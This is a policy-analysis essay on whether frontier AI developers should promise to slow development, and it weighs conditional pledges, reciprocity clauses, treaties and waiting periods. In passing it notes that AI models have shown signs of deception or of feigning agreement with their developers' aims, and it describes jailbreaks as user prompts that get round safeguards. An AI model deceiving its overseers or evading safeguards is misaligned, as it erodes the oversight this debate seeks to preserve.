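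Anthropic's commitment in September was modest. It promised to admit outside evaluators, but the limits on the pace of progress depended on other companies and on governments. As Franzen notes, Anthropic did not immediately reduce its training. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too.

### Something to hold a company to

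A public promise can change a company's behaviour even if the company is free to revise it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a "forcing function". Once a company has said what it thinks safe development requires, it will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. Employees who want the safety work done can point to a goal the company has already accepted.

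Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, saw this happen with jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards. Preventing them required researchers to build better filters, engineers to run the filters cheaply in live products, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal and put one senior official in charge of it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would have made less progress without a very similar policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is partly judging his own work, but his doubt about its value makes his account more believable.

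A published threshold also lets outsiders ask whether a company is now obliged to pause. After the Hugging Face attack, several safety experts argued that OpenAI might have crossed a "critical" threshold in its own policy, at which it has pledged to pause development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Without that policy, they could only have called the incident alarming. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had crossed the threshold, though it had shut down the unreleased model and restricted access to it.

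Governments can turn voluntary promises into rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and traces some later regulation, including California's, to these frameworks. Recruitment may also spread good practice. Amodei says that when new hires chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few hires have done so. This is a chief executive's anecdote, but rivals do compete hard for the same researchers.

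### Whether distant promises crowd out action today

A company could use a promise about the future as an excuse to do nothing now. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this worry some support by imagining the conditions for a pause that people might have set in 2020, such as AI showing signs of deception or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since met these conditions or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now.

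But no company had made those promises in 2020. If one had, it would have had to either pause or publicly break its word, and critics would have had a much stronger case than they can make from a hypothetical pledge. The example seems to support writing conditions down earlier and more precisely.

Anthropic's experience supports early pledges less well. Its policy drove a lot of work on jailbreaks while the ASL-3 standard was close and achievable, but the urgency disappeared for the next standard, ASL-4. Karnofsky describes the ASL-4 goals as "daunting and abstract". Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security bit by bit and hope that the deadline was far away. Yet Anthropic's leaders thought they might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. The deadline's distance mattered less than the fact that nobody saw a way to be ready for it without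 stopping for years. Karnofsky has since concluded that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

A pledge can avoid some of this by including steps that a company can take immediately. For example, the company could test its models against the trigger every quarter, or rehearse the slowdown by keeping its newest model out of research for a week and recording what breaks. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period may be useful practice, even if it delays very little. A company can also do more now while it prepares for a later slowdown. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz opposed forcing developers to slow down, but he already wanted them to move resources into safety work while governments laid the groundwork for slowing later.

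## The case for slowing only if rivals do

Many supporters of a slowdown think a developer's promise to slow down should apply only if comparable developers slow down too. Anthropic has defended this view in the most detail. When it dropped its earlier pause commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026).

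### Why a lone pause might achieve little

A catastrophe harms people regardless of whose model causes it, so the public faces the total risk from all developers, and each developer controls only its own part. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and its two rivals have a 3% chance each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company stops, the total falls only to about 6%.

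The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the example, suppose the careful company's research had been reducing its rivals' risk, and that each rival's risk rises from 3% to 3.5% when that research stops. The total risk is then back at 7%, so the pause has not reduced it.

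If both steps hold, a developer should promise to slow down, but only if the others do too. Total risk then falls without any developer giving up the lead.

The second step is more doubtful. A company that paused would still have its existing models, which Amodei himself considers very valuable for safety research. Its findings might become less relevant as rivals' models moved further ahead, but that would take time. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a leader that paused might reduce some of the pressure on its rivals to move quickly. If the pause were shorter than the company's lead, it would still be in first place afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

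A lone pause could also change what others do. GovAI thinks that if Anthropic had paused under its old policy, the pause would have credibly signalled that it took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. But Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*, argue that a unilateral pause would change which developer leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so there is little evidence either way.

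The same reasoning applies between countries. Amodei wrote in September that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown exceeded that lead (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the lead were six months, a pledge among American companies could delay frontier AI by only about six months in total, even if every company kept it. That may be enough for someone who thinks an extra year or less would make a big difference to safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years, so in his view China would have to slow down too.

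### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

The clauses that can oblige Anthropic to delay are in an appendix to its policy, which contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The appendix does not name any competitors. For the first two commitments, the relevant competitors are those that have or will soon develop a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated research), so a reckless company far behind the frontier does not count. Anthropic makes no exception for foreign companies or state projects, so a Chinese developer at the frontier presumably counts, although Anthropic would struggle to learn much about it. Judging any rival is awkward because one test for the threshold is whether a model could replace Anthropic's own research staff.

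Anthropic must delay while it is clearly ahead, but it gives no numbers for how "soon" a competitor might catch up or how "significant" its lead has to be. The delay also takes stronger proof to start than to end, since it requires clear evidence about every competitor to start but can end if Anthropic's beliefs change.

Anthropic must match its competitors' safety measures, delaying if necessary, only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of them cannot, the commitment does not apply.

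Anthropic's general upleveling commitment applies if it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match that protection. The commitment has no capability threshold, so it could apply today, but it does not necessarily require any delay.

Taken together, the commitments leave a large gap:

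| Competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Yes, until it can show that risk is contained or its lead has gone |
| One or more, all with a strong safety argument | Yes, if its own safety measures are worse |
| One or more, at least one without a strong safety argument | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | It uses its best judgement |

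The third row is the race that Anthropic is worried about, and it is probably the likeliest of the four.

None of these commitments depends directly on whether rivals slow down. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind halted tomorrow, Anthropic would not automatically have to follow, but their halt could still bind it indirectly. If they stopped before reaching the threshold and no other competitor was close, Anthropic might have the clear evidence it needs that nobody else will soon get there. The first commitment would then require it to delay once its own highly capable model was imminent. If the rivals stopped after crossing the threshold, they would already have such models, so Anthropic could not have that evidence. Its obligations would then depend on the quality of the rivals' safety arguments, even though they had stopped.

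### Expecting to slow down and promising to

Anthropic came closer to a reciprocal pledge to slow down in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark describe systems that would let frontier developers verify that others around the world had slowed or stopped, and would prevent anyone from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. If such systems existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

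Unlike the appendix, this statement is about rivals' pace. Favaro and Clark say that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check one another. If they mean that all of this must be in place before Anthropic slows down, an agreement between the American companies alone would not be enough.

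The word "expect" also makes the statement a forecast rather than a promise, so Anthropic could change its mind about slowing without breaking a commitment or having to announce the change. The statement doesn't specify how much automation would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last, or who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

Anthropic could have turned the expectation in its June statement into a promise when it revised its policy five weeks later, but none of the five changes it listed was a commitment to slow down if others did. By November, Amodei was arguing against a pause, although he still wanted a slower pace. A rival could reasonably quote the June statement when proposing a deal, but the statement is better evidence of what Anthropic would like to happen than of what it would do if the rival agreed to slow down.

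### Clauses that loosen safeguards

Reciprocity can also allow a developer to weaken its safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

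This clause covers AI self-improvement as well as the framework's other main categories, so a rival's recklessness could presumably let OpenAI end its promised halt under looser conditions.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. It said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic had such a clause too. According to GovAI, the 2023 version of its policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, which was much broader, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US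 government to act.

GovAI concludes that Anthropic's earlier commitments were all conditional in principle, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

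Anthropic can still cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk but proceeds partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, its Risk Report must explain how its models and protections compare with theirs and how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticise, but a company could still persuade itself that going ahead is justified.

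Several companies could use the same excuse to weaken their safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of ten, one company might release a dangerous model with safeguards worth 2, while two others have safeguards worth 8 and a clause like OpenAI's. Both could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the first company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would be judging whether it met that condition while under pressure to keep up.

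### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk have offered

Altman has mostly talked about slowing down together. In late July he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). At a staff meeting in September, he raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). He then told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

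Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026) that three days after backing Amodei's essay of 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and added that pacing is not stopping. But a company that doesn't wait for Congress can still wait for its competitors to slow down.

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), responded to Amodei's essay by posting "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction "correct" and said the details needed working through. Neither said what his own company would do, or what it would need from the others first.

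With these endorsements, a deal looks more plausible than it did in June, when Nolan thought one unlikely because three of the main developers were preparing to go public. But the endorsements were easy to give, because nobody has yet asked the endorsers to slow down first.

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop on its own for a while. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a company dealing with a security breach has strong reasons of its own to stop, so this doesn't show that it would accept a long delay for everyone's safety.

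### What if everyone waits?

The main objection to reciprocal pledges is that nobody may ever have to act on them. Suppose three companies each promise to slow down once the other two have. All three can keep racing for years without breaking their promises. They could also all slow down, but the promises give none of them a reason to go first.

A company's sincere pledge to slow down if its rivals do implies that it would rather slow down than race, provided the others slow down too. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios uses, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an assurance game, the companies can settle into either all racing or all slowing down, and the problem is getting them all to switch at once.

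David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised a more hostile version of the objection on the night of Amodei's first essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is unfair to anyone who sincerely thinks a lone slowdown would help the wrong people. But an outsider cannot easily tell that person from someone who just wants to sound responsible, because both keep racing.

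One reply is to bring in a verifier before anyone slows down. Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators because they make any later promise about pace checkable, and a company can admit them without waiting for its rivals. This removes one excuse for not slowing down, that rivals might cheat. But it doesn't get any company to slow down first, since evaluators can only confirm whether companies are still racing.

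A fixed start date deals with that more directly. Each company could promise to slow down from 1 March if the other named companies have signed the same promise by then. The condition is then a signature, which is easy to give, and all the companies start on the same day. For a pledge about automated research, the date could be 30 days after an adjudicator announces that AI has crossed the threshold. A company could still pull out at the last minute, so the others would need a right to leave as well.

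The companies would also have to decide how many signatures are enough, as countries do when they write a treaty. The Paris climate agreement required at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of global emissions, to join before it took effect, and it met that threshold in less than a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 specific states and has never come into force.

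Requiring every frontier developer to sign would similarly give the least careful one a veto. If four out of five were enough, no single developer could block the deal, but the four that signed would have to accept a rival that did not slow down. Whether they could tolerate that depends on which company stayed out. A threshold based on computing power, like the emissions test in the Paris agreement, would probably work better than a count of developers, because a small developer's refusal matters much less than a large one's.

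Under Lifland's plan, the US would pause first and negotiate afterwards, which would avoid the waiting and help show China that the US is serious. The US would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. It would begin the pause whatever its rivals did, but their actions would determine when the pause ended.

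## The case for slowing now, before any trigger

Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards reflects a wider view that waiting for a trigger is a mistake. A conditional pledge lets a developer go at full speed until someone announces that AI has crossed a threshold. People who hold this view doubt that anyone will recognise the threshold in time, and they expect a slowdown to be harder to enforce by then.

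### Why a trigger could come too late

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI training as soon as it took effect, without waiting for a trigger. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Some released models had already passed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many operations to train. The treaty would set conditions for lifting the ban, which might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

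Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because governments would then have to control how people run the model as well as controlling training, which would take more invasive inspections.

A model that can automate AI research is a particular problem for a treaty that relies on limiting hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough for a developer to train it without any monitoring. If automated researchers made the same improvements ten times as fast, this would take about five months. The treaty would therefore also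 restrict research into better algorithms. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world, making them harder for inspectors to find, and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

Unpredictability also makes an early stop harder to justify. If nobody can tell how close the danger is, nobody can rule out that stopping today would be years too early, and stopping would delay whatever cures and other benefits more capable AI might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because extinction is irreversible and they consider even a 10% chance of it unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or expects clear warnings first, has less reason to accept the delay.

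Scher and colleagues proposed the treaty in November 2025, when AI did much less of the research at frontier developers. They thought it would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that technical progress could undermine it. By their reasoning, a treaty is now more urgent but less likely to be enough.

Even a trigger in the right place might not stop a developer in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that halt a company only when auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected. Some dangers also arise earlier, since thieves could steal a company's algorithms and misuse them even if the company never builds a dangerous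 model.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doubts that anyone can tell how close AI development is to catastrophe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period. He wants to stop the car. Braking earlier would be enough if weak brakes were the only problem, but in fog the driver can't know how early to brake.

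### Should one company stop by itself?

In autumn 2026 the dispute turned to what a company should do if its rivals do not stop. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in an essay opposing the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Under SURA, a company that takes the risk of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its concerned employees, including those who work on safety, should resign. A country that shares these concerns should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

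Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Much of his hope therefore rests on Plan C, his name for what people do without one. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care most about safety first build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop today, nobody is left to carry out this plan.

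Whether stopping is worthwhile depends heavily on how much difference those companies would make by continuing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and 60% without one. If losing the careful companies cut that 60% to 50%, their stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause to about 33% to keep the overall chance of survival the same. If it cut the 60% only to 58%, raising the chance of a pause to about 16% would be enough. People who agree that a global pause is unlikely can therefore still disagree about SURA.

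Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for Plan A's failure. But he tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve the odds even under Plan C. He argues that advancing capabilities leaves less time for safety, and that people do raise the alarm when they resign from the main developers and explain why. He isn't convinced that Plan C is doomed, and doesn't think the case for SURA requires it to be.

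Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C is the same in practice as racing to win, because in both cases a group decides that it is on the good side and must therefore get there first. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong, such as logical debate rather than violence. Racing for a lead can work as well for a reckless company as for a careful one. Buterin thinks that AI circles around San Francisco have come to rely on a small coalition of people they trust, and should instead look for rules that a much larger group could accept. He holds these views with "medium confidence".

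Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy differently. He says its "Race to the Top" means getting rivals to copy its good practices, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says the example is more powerful when the leading company sets it, so Anthropic still has a reason to stay in front.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which he says he wants a bargain too. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to give up because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

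Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by preparing to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. The question is whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace's story includes a danger that Alexander's examples leave out. A careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, which Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to do. But the government in the story can arrest both groups, while a company that stops can't make its rivals stop. The story is therefore a better argument for governments stopping everyone, which Alexander also wants, than for one company stopping alone.

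Häggström relies more on duty than on strategy. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. He criticises Amodei for wanting waits of 60 to 90 days but being unwilling to adopt them without guarantees from competitors. This argument is persuasive if stopping delays the catastrophe. If a rival would cause it on the same date anyway, the company avoids the blame but doesn't delay the outcome.

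Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, expects a unilateral pause to make things worse. He argues that careful companies need a lead to take burdensome precautions, so if they paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Even if he is right about the timing, three years is not long to negotiate a treaty and build the means to enforce it.

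A country that slowed alone might lose less than a company would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies would have less to steal, and the American models they distil, or train their own models on, would be less advanced. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more as AI does more of the research. Both arguments support slowing better than stopping completely. If the US stopped, China could still advance without copying American models, and the extra computing power wouldn't speed up US research if nobody were allowed to use it for that.

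### Stopping first for a limited time

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving supports, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped capabilities research and invites other companies and countries to join. It moves the affected staff to safety research and products. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

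The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and it can adapt the definition as others join. Reciprocal pledges lack a first mover, and the company would become one with only a limited sacrifice.

Irving also disputes the assumption that a company will agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an immediate one. A conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. A limited pause only partly avoids this problem, because the company must eventually decide whether enough others have followed. But by then it has already paused, and it could set a date for that decision in advance.

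### How much time a waiting period gains

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small slowdown that has already begun. Häggström assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because six generations may be too many and because it assumes no progress during the waits.

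Research would continue during the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one. In a wait of w days, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done with the new one in w/s days. The wait therefore delays progress by only w − w/s days, or w(1 − 1/s). If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 5 days and a 90-day wait by 30.

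| Speed of research with the new model | One 14-day wait | One 90-day wait | Six 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 30 days | 28 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 60 days | 56 days |
| No research during the wait (Häggström's assumption) | 14 days | 90 days | 84 days |

The first row seems more realistic for six consecutive generations. Six increases of 1.5 times would make research about 11 times as fast, while six triplings would make it 729 times as fast. Because s is the speedup of research as a whole, a model that writes code three times as fast might have an s of only 1.5 if experiments are still slow. The formula holds only while the wait is shorter than the time the old model needs to build the next one. If the wait is longer, adding up separate waits tends to overstate the delay.

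A much more detailed calculation gives results of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with a model only slightly behind. The simpler calculation, with six waits and s = 1.5, gives 120 and 28 days. The close match for the longer wait is partly luck, since the number of generations is Häggström's guess, but both methods give delays far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

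Dividing progress into smaller steps weakens the rule only if some of those steps fall outside it. A 90-day rule that covers every step delays progress by a total of 60 days for two successive models that each make research 1.5 times as fast, compared with 50 days for a single model that makes it 2.25 times as fast.

Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and the formula partly supports him. The wait delays progress by almost nothing when a new model is only slightly better at research, and by close to its full length when the model is far better. It can therefore restrain a sudden jump without slowing ordinary progress much, which is a weakness to anyone who already considers ordinary progress dangerous.

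### What late detection costs

A pledge with a trigger can also take effect late because people are slow to notice that the trigger has been met. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, an adjudicator who is three months late would face AI able to do tasks about 1.8 times as long as those at the threshold, and after six months they would be about 3.2 times as long.

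Testing once a quarter could by itself mean that a crossed threshold is detected three months late. For a promise to stop, those three months of extra progress would outweigh all six of Häggström's 14-day waits, which total 84 days. A longer delay may already have happened. If METR is right to suspect that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's research threshold, the November announcement came about four months late, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow by a factor of about 2.2.

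These figures are based on task length, which is only a rough measure of the capability that matters. A model that can do tasks three times as long may not be three times as dangerous or make research three times as fast. The calculation also assumes steady growth. A six-month lag would be more serious than the trend suggests if automation were accelerating research, and less serious if experiments or computing power became a bottleneck. Developers may also have unreleased models that are ahead of the ones outsiders have measured.

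### Earlier triggers, longer waits and less computing power

Supporters of conditional pledges can respond by adding a safety margin. Suppose experts decide that the danger starts when AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month. If they expect to notice six months late, they should set the trigger at about 50 hours. If they expect to notice three months late, they can set it at about 90 hours.

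A margin works if the experts know roughly where the danger starts and how late they will be. Scher and colleagues doubt that experts know where the danger starts. If it starts at 40 hours, a trigger at 50 is still too late. Supporters could set the trigger even lower, but if they set it low enough, today's models will already meet it and the pledge will require a slowdown now.

Longer waits would help more. Lifland supports Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days as a first step, but wants a longer period. At s = 1.5, gaining a year over six generations would take waits of about six months each. A freeze would be stricter, barring every model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. The company would then have to do without the faster researcher until someone lifted the rule, rather than getting it after a wait.

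In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose instead to limit the share of computing power that developers use for capabilities research. Developers would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Developers would then move some of it from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think even this would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something more durable.

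A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period does little until a much better model arrives. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a LessWrong post, rates caps as similar to or slightly better than waits and freezes. It recommends combining a cap with a wait or freeze if politics allows, because the cap works sooner and the wait or freeze has more effect over the long term.

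Politics may not allow either. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their treaty. Leicht (2026) thinks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. An early pause that ended that way could also use up the support needed for a later one. Leicht finds a slower pace more promising but says nobody has agreed what it means, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that might not follow.

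Leicht still expects governments to try to control the pace in the near future, perhaps because of harmful incidents or because policymakers start to hear about recursive self-improvement. If governments become willing to act only then, they will face the same political problem as with a late trigger. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest introducing their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. Governments could begin these early stages without agreeing to stop AI development.

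## The case against promising to slow

Some critics think, for different reasons, that frontier developers should not promise to slow down, even if the trigger is far off. Those who worry about China think a pledge would be dangerous because it might actually slow developers down. Others doubt that automated research will run out of control, so they expect a pledge to guard against nothing. Some of the best-known critics want AI to slow down and object only to companies deciding how.

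### Slowing down could let China lead

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, warned in July that the US was in danger of losing the AI race. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just beaten the leading American models on several benchmarks and become the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "self-sabotage". He thinks the race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by releasing the open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months.

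Many supporters of slowing also believe that democracies must stay ahead. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei says authoritarian states must not build it first. They disagree with opponents mainly about how much the US can slow without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The US company could then slow to little more than half speed and still match the Chinese company's pace. This margin would shrink if China pooled its computing power in one project or if export controls failed.

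Leavy's point about open-weight models is harder to answer. A developer can keep a new model out of its own research for 90 days, but if it publishes the model on the first day, everyone else can use it in their research. A legally required wait would therefore have to delay publication too. If automated research triggered the wait, only open models capable of doing that research would be affected.

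*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists five barriers to achieving a joint slowdown. Four come from Anthropic's June report: arms control took decades to build, developers can hide training runs more easily than states can hide missile silos, compliance checks would have to cover developers everywhere, and chipmakers would have to take part. The fifth is China, which the report did not mention. Goldstein thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the US lead in AI.

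Yet Goldstein says Anthropic is "absolutely right" to issue a warning, and thinks a collective effort may be essential even though it is unlikely to succeed. If he is right about the barriers, a reciprocal pledge that includes China may never take effect. In that case it would not help China, because no American company would have slowed down.

Some predictions that rivals would never agree already look too confident. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down. In September, the four biggest AI companies, including Musk's, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, so Giansiracusa may still be mostly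 right.

China would also need terms it could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who think American supporters and opponents of slowing both want to contain China. Amodei's plan gives some support to this view, since it includes strict export controls as well as talks with China. He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

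The worry about China is a strong objection to a unilateral promise to stop for years, but a much weaker one to a short delay. It does not rule out a reciprocal pledge that binds American companies only if Chinese companies slow down too.

### Lives and wealth lost to delay

Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, a long slowdown would mean many avoidable deaths and less wealth. A conditional pledge delays nothing until AI reaches the trigger, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the slowdown. Going at full speed can also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The harm from delay is a strong objection to an indefinite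 halt but a weak one to a 90-day wait, so it is mainly a reason to give a pledge a release condition that developers can realistically meet.

### A rule written too early

A developer that writes a trigger today has to guess which measurements will still be meaningful in a few years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. If a cautious company had promised at the start of those four years to stop once AI wrote more than half of its code, the threshold would have seemed sensible and distant. The company would now have to stop, even though people still set most of the direction of its research.

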